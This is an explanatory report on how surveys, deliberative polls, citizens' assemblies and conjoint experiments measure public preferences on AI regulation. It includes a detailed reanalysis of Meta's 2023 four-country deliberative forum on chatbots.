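# Games, deliberative polls, assemblies and surveys as ways to learn what the public wants from AI rules

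## What a valid public preference would be

Public consultation on artificial intelligence (AI) means asking people outside government and the industry how AI systems should behave and what rules should bind the companies that build them. Governments, AI companies and academic researchers run opinion surveys, bring panels of citizens together for days of discussion, set up websites where people vote on one another's proposals, and stage games about an imagined future. Two well-run consultations can give different answers to what looks like the same question, because the methods measure different things.

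### Five methods and their targets

A survey puts fixed questions to a sample of people and counts the answers. It aims to measure raw opinion, meaning what people answer without preparation. They respond within seconds and choose from options the pollster wrote.

A deliberative poll surveys the same people twice. James Fishkin, now at Stanford, originated the method in 1988, and Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* describes the steps. A random sample answers the questions, receives balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend in moderated small groups, questions competing experts, and then answers the original questions again. Organisers usually survey a control group as well. The method aims to measure considered opinion, which is what the public would conclude if everyone had the same chance to learn and discuss, even if nobody outside the poll holds that opinion yet.

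In a citizens' assembly, members chosen by lottery study an issue together and write joint recommendations. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, a chapter for the intergovernmental organisation OECD, puts the normal minimum at four full days in person. Because members negotiate the text, it shows what the group would recommend, which may differ from the average of its members' private views. Česnulaitytė, in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, another OECD chapter, distinguishes processes that aim for informed recommendations from those that aim for citizen opinion.

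Polis is open-source software where people write short statements and vote on each other's (agree, disagree or pass). It groups voters by how they vote, and the organisers look for statements that win support across the groups.

In a scenario game, players take roles or contribute moves in an imagined future, and the record shows what they do in a role. If someone playing the head of an AI company hides a failed safety test, her choice is much better evidence of the pressures on such a person, or of the designer's idea of those pressures, than of the rule she would vote for outside the game.

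A measurement is valid when it captures what its user set out to learn, so whether any of these methods is valid depends on the purpose. Stanford University reports that at a 2010 deliberative poll on political reform in Britain, support for full disclosure of politicians' and civil servants' contacts with lobbyists fell from 89% of participants before deliberation to 59% after. Both figures can be correct. A minister who wants to know how voters will greet a disclosure rule next week needs the first, while a committee that wants to know whether support would last once people had studied the rule needs the second.

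Choosing the statement with the most agreement across groups can also give a different result from choosing the one with the most supporters overall. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) imagine one statement approved by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, and another approved by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans. A rule that rewards cross-party support prefers the second statement, because its lowest approval in either party is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. But if the parties are the same size, only about a third of people support the second statement, while 45% support the first. Even if the software applied the rule correctly, an official would be wrong to report the second statement as "what the public wants".

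### Four tests

One test is whether the participants are representative, meaning they resemble the public whose view the organisers want to know. Age, region and income are the easier traits to match. Fishkin, whom Revel and Pénigaud quote, wants the sample to match "in both demographics and attitudes". Attitudes matter a good deal for AI, because a panel with the right number of pensioners but far too many AI enthusiasts would not be representative.

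Participants are informed when they understand what they would give up under each option and were briefed by people who did not favor one side. Ordinary survey respondents have little reason to become this informed, because one person's opinion has so little effect that studying the issue is hardly worth the time. Stanford University uses the social scientists' term "rational ignorance" for this.

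An answer is stable if the same person gives it again when nothing relevant has happened in between. If someone changes her mind after a serious AI accident, that doesn't make her earlier answer unstable.

The remaining test is sensitivity to framing. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is presented rather than what it asks. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, describe a Cold War experiment that asked Americans whether to let communist reporters into the United States. Interviewers first asked half the sample whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half then agreed to admit the communist reporters. Only 37% agreed in the half that wasn't asked about Russia first.

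Meeting one of these tests can make another harder to meet. Four days of learning produce better-informed members, but few people can spare four days, which is why Chwalisz recommends paying members and helping with childcare. Discussion also makes participants less typical of the public, which hasn't had it. How much each test matters also depends on the target. Raw opinion doesn't have to be informed, for example, and a game that explores how a crisis might unfold doesn't need representative players, provided nobody later reports their moves as what the public wants.

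### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample will differ from the population by luck. For a share p in a sample of n people, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The factor 1.96 corresponds to a 95% confidence level. If pollsters drew many samples and put this margin around each result, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true share. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, so pollsters normally use that value as the worst case.

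For 60 people, about as many as sit in some citizens' assemblies, the square root of 0.25/60 is 0.065, and the margin is about 13 percentage points. For 202 people it is 7 points, and for 1,000 it is 3. A vote of 55% among 60 people is therefore compatible with anything from 42% to 68% in the population. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes four times as many people. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, notes that going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 gains only about one point. Subgroups have wider margins: with 200 Hispanic respondents in a survey of 1,000, the margin for Hispanic opinion is 6.9 points.

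The formula holds only for random samples in which people do not decide for themselves whether to take part. AAPOR says it does not apply to opt-in online surveys. Pollsters who work with volunteers sometimes publish a "credibility interval" instead, which looks the same but depends on assumptions that may be hard to check. The bias from self-selection does not shrink as the sample grows, so a million volunteers can give a less accurate result than a thousand people drawn at random. For an assembly, 13 points is better treated as a lower bound, because some people picked by the lottery will decline, and members who have spent days persuading one another no longer give independent answers.

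### Steady totals, changing people

Poll totals can stay the same while many people change their answers. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people in March whether the government should license powerful AI models, and 600 say yes and 400 say no. In September the same people again divide 600 to 400, but 200 have switched from yes to no and 200 from no to yes. A newspaper reports that opinion has held firm, although 40% of the people have changed their answer.

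In real survey data, totals can stay stable while many people change their answers. Zaller and Feldman give figures from an American panel that answered the same questions in January and June 1980. Roughly 41% favoured cooperation with Russia in January and 43% in June, and the share giving any other answer changed by no more than about four points. But only half of the respondents gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance alone. Answers to a question about cutting government services showed almost the same pattern.

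Individuals' answers change more than the national average does, and Druckman and Leeper (2011), in *Is Public Opinion Stable?*, attribute much of this difference to individual errors that cancel out. If 40% of people report a little more support than last time and 40% a little less, the average stays the same. Their running example is the Patriot Act, the American surveillance law of 2001. National support for it changed little over the years, but in experiments, individuals' answers changed with the wording of the question and the argument they had heard most recently.

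The total is enough when a government only needs to know whether a majority backs licensing, even if many people change their answers. But a stable total is weak evidence that people hold opinions, because a large survey would find about 50% support every time if every respondent tossed a coin. Stable individual answers do not prove that opinions are well reasoned either. Druckman and Leeper point out that people with strong attitudes tend to seek out evidence they agree with and argue away the rest, so some of the firmest answers come from people who no longer consider opposing evidence.

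### Non-attitudes

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse gave the best-known explanation of why half of a panel would change its answers within six months. As Zaller and Feldman summarise it, many people have no meaningful opinion on an issue but politely pick one of the options offered, almost at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

In the strict form of the theory, respondents either never change their answer or answer at random. Suppose a pollster asks 100 people the same yes-or-no question twice, and 30 of them hold a fixed view while the other 70 answer at random. About 35 of those 70 will give the same answer both times by chance. The pollster will then find that about 65 people answered consistently, though fewer than half of them have an opinion.

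Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that people do have stable attitudes, but survey questions are vague, so respondents express the same attitude with different answers each time. Zaller and Feldman reject both this view and the view that people lack stable attitudes. They argue that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons come to mind at that moment.

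Their evidence comes partly from an earlier study, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), in which interviewers asked several hundred Americans about three domestic policies in May and again in June, and invited them to say what they were thinking about. Across the two interviews, about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side of an issue. Even the least informed usually had one or two relevant things to say, which counts against the idea that they had no thoughts about the issues. But respondents' answers to the policy questions were unusually steady, so the study is better evidence that people are ambivalent than that ambivalence makes them change their answers.

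These explanations call for different remedies. A pollster who suspects non-attitudes should make "don't know" an easy answer and report how many people choose it. If the wording is to blame, clearer questions will help. If people are ambivalent, they need time to weigh their reasons against each other, which is the best argument for deliberation.

### Constructed preferences

Slovic's 1995 review of psychological experiments on choice, *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often form their preferences while answering instead of reporting ones they already hold. Economic theories of rational choice require that a preference stay the same when the options are described in equivalent ways ("description invariance") and when the question is asked in equivalent ways ("procedure invariance"). The review is mostly about failures of procedure invariance, which bear directly on any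 comparison between a survey and a game.

In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, players considered two bets, each worth 9 chips on average. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Players split about evenly when asked to choose between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time, as did 87% of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

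The gap is even larger in a policy example. Researchers described two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When respondents chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Judging by their answers, only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. Slovic argues that people making a choice focus on the most important attribute, which is also the easiest to defend, while people filling in a number trade lives against money. It is hard to say which result is the public's "real" preference.

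The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed their 1979 experiments to discredit the evidence for such reversals, but reproduced them instead. Later researchers eliminated reversals, but only in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

Rules for AI invite both problems. Few people have come across the question of whether a company should need a licence to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, but many will answer it anyway. Those who do care about AI want several things at once, such as safety, privacy, cheap services and secure jobs, and have no settled way to trade one against another. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences in such cases, where choices are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. People also don't get the repetition and feedback that reduced the reversals in markets, because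 nobody tries one licensing regime and then another to compare them. The risk is probably smaller for questions close to daily experience, such as whether a chatbot must say that it is a machine.

Slovic says that designers of consultations should work as architects of a defensible value, not as archaeologists who uncover one, an image he takes from a 1993 article he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein. That is sensible advice, but it makes the designer partly responsible for the answer, because an assembly's briefing papers and a game's roles help produce the preference.

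### Whether there is a public will to measure

Some critics, whose arguments Revel and Pénigaud collect, go further and deny that a fixed public will exists. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu held that "public opinion does not exist", and sociologists who follow him object that pollsters decide which issues are worth asking about and so help shape the opinion they report. Other critics draw on voting theory, in which the difficulty remains even if all individuals know exactly what they want.

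Revel and Pénigaud show this with seven voters and three options, which could be licensing (L), stricter liability (S) and no new rules (N). Four voters rank them L, S, N, two rank them S, N, L, and one ranks them N, S, L. If the option with the most first choices wins, licensing wins with four of the seven. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, so stricter liability wins with 9 points to licensing's 8. The voters' rankings are the same in both cases, and both methods have respectable defenders.

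Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) take the opposite side in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They write that "the will of humanity can be sensed" and propose that will as the goal for both governments and powerful AI systems. Konya works at Remesh, a company whose platform gathers and combines opinions, so he has a stake in the answer. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Konya and colleagues define the will of humanity as the full set of individuals' considered preferences and concede that reaching a single decision requires a rule for combining them. They take no position on which rule is right, and the seven-voter example shows how much the decision depends on the rule.

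Revel and Pénigaud defend measurement more modestly. They argue that a consultation can produce a "reasonable representation" of the public, one that responds to real changes in what people think but is still an interpretation of their views and can be wrong. They would use it to guide decisions but not to make binding ones.

On that view, a method can still be judged by its stated target, because the target implies a claim that could prove false. A survey of raw opinion fails if a second random sample, asked the same question in the same week, gives a clearly different result. The claim behind a deliberative poll is hypothetical, because it concerns what the whole public would think after a weekend with the briefing papers, but organisers can give the same papers to another sample and check whether its opinions shift the same way. They can also convene a second assembly on the same question,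 or repeat a game with new players in the same roles. However, repetition will not expose a fault in the list of options. If a questionnaire never offers a ban on some use of AI, repeating it will not reveal support for one.

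## Surveys of what people want from AI rules

Polls regularly find large majorities in favour of AI safeguards. In September 2026, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But people may endorse almost any reasonable-sounding safeguard if they aren't told its drawbacks. Some researchers try to address this by including opposing arguments in the questionnaire, and others by making respondents choose between competing goals.

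### Arguments before the answer

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asks respondents to decide as if they were policymakers, a method it calls a "policymaking simulation". As Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, respondents first read a briefing on what AI programs do, their benefits and people's worries about them. For most proposals, they then rate how convincing they find arguments for and against. They score the proposal's acceptability from 0 to 10, and finally say whether they favour or oppose it. Experts from both sides of the debate check the text beforehand. Respondents are better informed than in an ordinary poll, but they work alone, usually for about 20 minutes, and cannot ask anyone questions.

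Under the main proposal, a program that helps decide who gets a loan, a job, a medical treatment or a government benefit would have to pass a test before anyone could use it. The government or an approved third party would run the test. Other proposals would let the government audit programs already in use and make companies disclose, on request, how they trained their programs.

Kull and his team put these questions to 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. The second round ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025 and had 1,202 adults. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes that round in full. Both samples came from opt-in panels, and the researchers weighted them to match the population.

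| Proposal | 2024, all | Republicans / Democrats | 2025, all | Republicans / Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before use | 81% | 76 / 88 | 79% | 84 / 81 |
| Government audits | 77% | 74 / 82 | 78% | 82 / 78 |
| Disclosure of training data | 72% | 67 / 81 | 74% | 77 / 76 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 83% | 83 / 85 | 80% | 83 / 81 |
| Treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 77 / 85 | 74% | 75 / 77 |

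Support for tests, audits and disclosure hardly changed in 17 months. Even a random sample of 1,202 people would have a margin of error of about 3 points, so changes of one or two points are not evidence of a shift. The majorities recurred in different samples at different times, even after the surveys changed panel suppliers and widened their target population from registered voters to all adults.

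The totals held steady, but the parties moved in opposite directions. Republican support for tests rose by 8 points while Democratic support fell by 7, and support for audits and disclosure followed the same pattern. One plausible reason is that the federal government, which would oversee the tests, had passed from a Democratic president to a Republican one. If so, the answers partly reflected trust in whoever was in office. The surveys did not test this, and differences between the panels may also have contributed. The totals also cannot show whether individuals kept their views, because the researchers did not interview the same people twice. Since the two questionnaires were nearly identical, any slant in the first would have reappeared in the second.

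It is hard to tell how much the arguments changed respondents' views. In 2025, the five arguments for testing each convinced between 77% and 84% of respondents, and the five against each convinced between 59% and 69%. At least half of the sample must therefore have found arguments on both sides convincing, which fits Zaller and Feldman's picture of ambivalent respondents. Yet 79% favoured the tests. Respondents saw no arguments about audits, and 78% favoured them, although by then they had read ten arguments about testing. To measure the arguments' effect, the researchers would have needed a control group that answered without reading them.

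The balance of the text is also open to dispute, even though experts reviewed it. One argument for testing uses the example of a real program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, and none of the opposing arguments has an example as vivid. The opposing arguments do include higher prices and slower innovation. But just before the final question, respondents saw the proposal again with a list of the tests' goals and nothing about the tests' cost.

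"Favour" also includes lukewarm support. Only 70% gave the tests a score above 5, the point that the questionnaire labels "just tolerable". So at least 9 of the 79 percentage points in favour came from people who found the proposal tolerable at best.

### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random, and the researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. The online game Moral Machine applies the same analysis to choices about self-driving cars.

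Suppose a government wants to know how much people care about two features of an AI law: whether it aims at safety or innovation, and whether public authorities or technology firms write it. That makes four packages. A computer assembles 200 pairs at random, and each package appears 100 times. In this invented example, people choose as follows:

| Package | Times chosen out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Safety, public authorities | 60 |
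| Safety, technology firms | 54 |
| Innovation, public authorities | 46 |
| Innovation, technology firms | 40 |

Respondents chose safety packages 114 times out of 200 (57%) and innovation packages 43% of the time. The difference gives the law's purpose a weight of 14 points. They chose packages in which public authorities write the rules 53% of the time and packages in which firms do 47% of the time, so the choice of rule-writer has a weight of 6 points. Safety and innovation packages were paired with public authorities equally often, so a preference for public authorities cannot explain the 14 points.

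People in such an experiment must choose one package and give up the other, so they cannot have everything. They do not have to say how much they value safety.

### Safety and innovation in seven countries

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in December 2025 with 14,239 people, at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Each proposal specified whether it would strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply nationally or internationally.

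Each respondent read a short account of the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, then saw three pairs of proposals. They picked the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). They did the same for policing and for warfare, making nine choices in all.

Across all countries, respondents were 12.5 percentage points more likely to prefer a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation. Putting technology firms in charge lowered support by 2.9 points, and international rules raised it by 2.9. Results differed greatly between countries. In the table, an asterisk marks estimates whose margins of error include zero.

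| Country | Safety, not innovation | Firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that citizens in all seven countries put safety first. That conclusion is too strong for India and China, where the weighted estimates are small and uncertain. The preferences for government over firms and for international rules over national ones are also far from universal. Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Chinese respondents wanted national rules.

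The 12.5-point weight understates the preference for safety over innovation because it includes pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose. In those pairs, about 43% of the total, purpose could not affect the choice. The gap in the remaining 57% must have been about 22 points, which means that people chose safety about 61% of the time when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation. By the same arithmetic, the American figure is about 65%. Both are clear majorities, but well below the 79% who favoured testing in Maryland's survey.

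The ratings give the sceptic some support. On average, respondents rated every type of proposal above the midpoint of 4, from about 4.5 for the least popular combination (innovation, firms, national) to 4.8 for the most popular. The ratings alone show mild public approval of everything, and only the forced choice showed a clear order of priority. That order also has limits, because respondents had to pick one of two forms of regulation even if they wanted neither, and choosing safety did not commit them to giving up any particular amount of innovation.

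These samples, too, came from an opt-in panel. About 39% of respondents failed a check that asked them to ignore a question about news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Their answers seem to have added noise but not produced the results, since the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed.

Education is a more serious concern because only 3% of the British sample had a low level of education, and the survey firm gave some respondents sixteen times the average weight to compensate. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put 8.5 points less weight on safety than people with none of these. A panel with too few less-educated people will therefore tend to understate the public's preference for safety, unless the weighting corrects for this.

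### Question order and wording

Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the order of the three topics, so their survey also tested the effect of question order. Order did not significantly change the preference for safety, but it did change the preference for government over firms, which was 4.0 points stronger in the second topic people saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. The average over all three was 2.9 points, so the preference in the first topic must have been below one point. People may have worked out their view of government regulation as they went along, as Slovic would expect, or they may have tired and started using a simple rule. Either way, a survey that asked about only one topic would probably have found almost no preference between government and firms.

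The order of the proposals had a larger effect. Respondents chose the one listed first 55.8% of the time, 11.6 points more often than the other, which is nearly as large as the effect of safety. Randomisation cancels this out in the estimates, but it would bias the result of a poll that always lists the same option first.

The polling firm YouGov says question wording can mislead in two main ways, and it has run experiments on both. A question may include a reason to support one side but none for the other. Asking people whether they agree with a statement can also mislead, because people tend to agree whatever the statement says, which is called acquiescence bias.

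Giving respondents reasons for only one side does not always change their answers much. In April 2023, YouGov split respondents into three groups and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% among those who read no arguments, 61% among those who read the case for a pause and 60% among those who read both sides. The best evidence on acquiescence comes from research on topics other than AI. In experiments on belief in conspiracy theories, acquiescence inflated some estimates by half or more.

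Asking people whether they agree with a statement about AI rules does not always produce the highest support for regulation. In a 2025 poll by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey that offered three answers instead, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 26% said "about the right amount" and 8% said "too much". The word "strictly" probably lowered the first figure. Comparing separate polls cannot isolate the effect of question format. That would require randomly assigning the formats to respondents within one survey.

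Polls on related questions can give very different results, as two did in November 2025, when Congress was considering whether to stop states from regulating AI. *Large bipartisan majority of Americans want a single national AI development policy* (2025), a release from the technology industry group TechNet, reported that 75% of registered voters wanted such a policy. In the same month, the Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found that 57% opposed and only 19% supported using a military spending bill to "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". The institute had publicly warned against such a measure. The difference may partly reflect wording, since "block states" sounds heavy-handed next to the more orderly "single national policy". Some respondents may also have disliked the use of a military bill.

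Both results can be accurate, because each two-sided question left out the position that most people seem to have held. *The AI Safety Majority*, from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, offered voters a wider choice. Half wanted states to be free to act until Congress passed federal rules, 20% wanted states to keep that freedom indefinitely, and 16% would bar state rules. Someone who chose the first option could truthfully tell one pollster that she wants a national policy and tell the other that she opposes blocking the states.

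Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported a higher figure, 70%, against prohibiting state laws, but its question told respondents that a prohibition could weaken protections for children. In January 2026 the Institute for Family Studies tried to use strictly neutral wording and found that 62% wanted states to be free to regulate AI. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, find it reassuring that some respondents complained that this survey favoured the AI industry. These complaints are weak evidence that the wording was neutral, because someone who hates AI may think even a neutral question favours the industry.

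The term "AI" causes problems in surveys. Two well-known 2025 polls disagreed about whether Americans see more benefits or more drawbacks in AI. The newsletter secondraven interviewed 500 adults for *What Do People Really Think About AI?* and found that they were picturing different things. Maryland's researchers reduce this problem by naming specific uses, such as deciding on loans.

### When the question states a cost

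Most American voters still support strict AI rules when a question mentions slower innovation, contrary to what the sceptic would expect. In March 2025, 62% wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair "even if it slows innovation", and 20% preferred fewer rules even if that increased the risk, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025). The 62% is not directly comparable with Maryland's 79%, because virtually everyone in Maryland's survey answered "favour" or "oppose". Among the Change Research respondents who took a side, 76% preferred strict rules.

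People rate some goals as more important than others even when they do not have to choose between them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll in which Americans rated each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

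Surveys conflict on whether people would accept limits on AI that might mean losing ground to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, found in April 2026 that most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll from that September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. People may see "stricter regulation" and "slowing down" as different sacrifices, but the surveys also differed in pollster, sample and month, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the wording.

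The sceptic's case is strongest on international rules. In Maryland's 2024 survey, 77% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, wanted the United States to work towards an international agency that would inspect large AI projects. But when Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, they split 51% to 49%, and six in ten Republicans preferred to act alone. Americans in the conjoint experiment also gave international rules a weight of almost zero. Maryland asked about a specific treaty with safeguards, which is different from "coordination", but its 77% is clearly not evidence that Americans prefer international rules to national ones.

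Questionnaires can include trade-offs, which change some conclusions more than others. The surveys have mostly left out the size of the trade-off. "Slower innovation" might mean waiting a month for a better chatbot or five years for a cancer drug, and respondents have to assume an amount themselves. A conjoint experiment could include the size as a feature of each proposal. If a safety test raised a proposal's chances of being chosen by 12 percentage points and a price increase of $5 a month lowered them by 6, respondents would be treating the test as worth roughly $10 a month. That figure would still depend on the format of the question, as the answers did in Slovic's road-safety example.

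## Deliberative polls on AI: Meta's four-country forum and its successors

Participants in a deliberative poll can ask experts questions that survey respondents have nobody to ask, such as what they would lose if innovation slowed. On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should treat their users, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. ChatGPT had been released eleven months earlier, so the answers are now mainly of historical interest, but the organisers published enough detail to test the method.

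Meta ran the event, its second "Community Forum", with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that applies psychology to policy. James Fishkin, who directs the lab, said in its *Navigating the Future of AI* that the forum "revealed the public's considered judgments". That is true only if the participants resembled the public and learned something about chatbots, and if the discussion caused the changes in their views.

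### How the forum worked

YouGov first interviewed 16,344 members of its opt-in panels, about 4,000 in each country. It asked all of them whether they would like to join a series of online discussions, and 5,476 (34%) were interested, according to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024). The organisers invited 3,974 of these volunteers, the treatment group, and used the other 1,502 as a control group. The assignment was random, according to *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the forum's data.

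Only 39% of the people invited took part, or about 9% of everyone YouGov had interviewed. Members of the control group only had to fill in a second questionnaire, and 1,108 of them (74%) did.

Participants received briefing materials with arguments for and against 38 proposals, which an advisory committee had vetted. They then met by video in randomly formed groups, typically of 5 to 12 people. Software moderated the discussions on a Stanford platform that Taiwan also used for an assembly in 2024. Anyone who wanted to speak joined a visible queue and had up to 45 seconds per turn. The software prompted people who had stayed silent, intervened when someone was rude, and moved to the next proposal when the group voted to do so. Each group also wrote questions for panels of competing experts.

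After the event, the participants and a control group, which had received no briefing and joined no discussion, answered the survey again. For most proposals, they gave a rating from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) or said they did not know. Because the second survey came right after the weekend, it cannot show whether any change lasted.

### What participants learned

Both questionnaires included five factual questions about chatbots. Averaged over the five, the share of participants who answered correctly rose in every country:

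| Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 30% | 34% |
| Germany | 36% | 48% |
| Spain | 35% | 45% |
| United States | 41% | 50% |

The largest gains came on a question about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots sometimes make up. In Germany, 40% of participants knew what the term meant before the weekend event and 60% knew afterwards. Scores on other questions barely rose. The share of American participants who could identify what kind of data companies use to train language models rose only from 20% to 24%, although the briefing contained the answer.

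So participants ended up better informed, but still not well informed. That may matter less than it seems, because a person can decide whether a chatbot should use her old conversations without knowing how a company trained it. But she does need to understand what she would give up under each option, and only one of the five questions, about the challenges of using chatbots, came close to testing that.

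### Subtracting the control group

Most opinions changed only a little. Chang and colleagues track 144 average ratings (36 proposals in four countries), and only one changed by more than a full point among participants. That rating was for the proposal that chatbots should draw on people's past conversations, without telling them, to improve the service. Support for this proposal fell in all four countries, and American opposition rose from 36% to 52%.

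Some of that might have happened without any discussion, since answering a questionnaire can itself make people think. The organisers therefore calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

In Brazil, participants' average rating fell by 1.06, from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose by 0.10, from 5.75 to 5.85. The estimated effect is therefore −1.06 − 0.10 = −1.16, or −1.15 when Chang and colleagues use unrounded figures. Comparing only the final ratings would have given −1.83, which includes a gap of 0.67 that existed before the discussion.

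The same calculation gives smaller effects elsewhere. An asterisk marks an estimate that is not statistically significant.

| Country | Participants | Controls | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.08 → 4.02 | 5.75 → 5.85 | −1.15 |
| Germany | 4.14 → 3.23 | 4.43 → 3.98 | −0.46* |
| Spain | 5.04 → 4.34 | 5.07 → 4.85 | −0.49 |
| United States | 5.11 → 4.15 | 5.14 → 4.77 | −0.60 |

Americans in the control group, who had no briefing or discussion, also became more opposed, and their shift was more than a third as large as the participants'. In Germany, the control group's shift was about half as large as the participants'. Without a control group, the organisers would have overstated the weekend's effect in three of the four countries.

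Of the 144 estimates, 30 were statistically significant: 11 in Spain, 8 in Germany, 7 in Brazil and 4 in the United States. Chance alone would produce about 7. Deliberation clearly changed some opinions, but the American result is not far above the 2 expected by chance.

The calculation also assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Random assignment would normally justify this assumption, but 61% of the people invited never took part, while only 26% of the controls dropped out. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who fill in a form.

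Germany's largest estimated effect, +1.01, is a good reason for caution. It concerned whether chatbots should take their information mainly from organisations in the user's own country. Participants' support rose from 5.32 to 5.80, while the control group's fell from 6.02 to 5.49, so more than half of the estimated effect came from people who had not attended. Groups that start apart by chance tend to move closer together when measured again, which would inflate this estimate.

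Some of the apparent persuasion came from people forming an opinion for the first time. American support for letting chatbots use past conversations, if users know about it and can delete them, rose from 67% to 78%. Opposition fell by only 3 points, while "do not know" fell from 11% to 3%. This is one of the better arguments for the method. If many people answer ordinary polls without holding a real opinion, a weekend that gives them time to form one is useful even when few opponents become supporters.

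### Whether participants resembled the public

Chang and colleagues call the participants "highly representative" of the four populations and conclude that the results apply to the public at large. Part of their evidence is that participants and controls had similar opinions before the event. But YouGov recruited the controls from the same 5,476 people who wanted to take part. If AI enthusiasts were more likely to volunteer, both groups would contain too many of them and still match, so the similarity is not evidence that either group represents the public.

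YouGov had also interviewed 10,868 people who did not express interest. The organisers could have used them as a better comparison group and checked how their views differed from the volunteers'.

Participants and controls also did not always match at the start. In Germany, they differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals, when chance would produce about two. The figures for Brazil, Spain and the United States were three, two and one. Chang and colleagues reply that the German gaps were small and that both groups were on the same side of each issue. But the largest gap, 1.1 points on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, was bigger than any effect of deliberation they report for Germany. A starting gap of that size is a concern when they report half-point changes as results.

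A more direct sign of self-selection is that 59.5% of the American participants said before the event that they had used "ChatGPT or similar chatbots". In surveys of American adults, the Pew Research Center found that 18% had ever used ChatGPT in July 2023 and 23% had in February 2024. The forum's question was broader, since "similar chatbots" could include rival products and perhaps customer-service bots on shopping sites. That would explain some of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain a threefold difference.

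YouGov weighted the American sample by age, gender, race and education, which cannot correct for an excess of chatbot users. Support for letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher among American users than among non-users. Before the discussions, 37% of American participants favoured this. If the gap was 25 points, and users made up 60% of the sample but only 18% of the public, support among the public would have been about 27%. Here the correction would only enlarge the cautious majority, but on a more evenly divided question it could reverse the result.

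Weighting also gives some small groups a lot of influence. Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants had no more than primary education. After weighting, they appear to make up about 22% of the Brazilian sample, so each of them counts for nearly three people. Spain had only four such participants, so one person changing her mind would move the group's result by 25 points. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe how this Spanish group differed from everyone else, with gaps of 30 to 40 points on one proposal.

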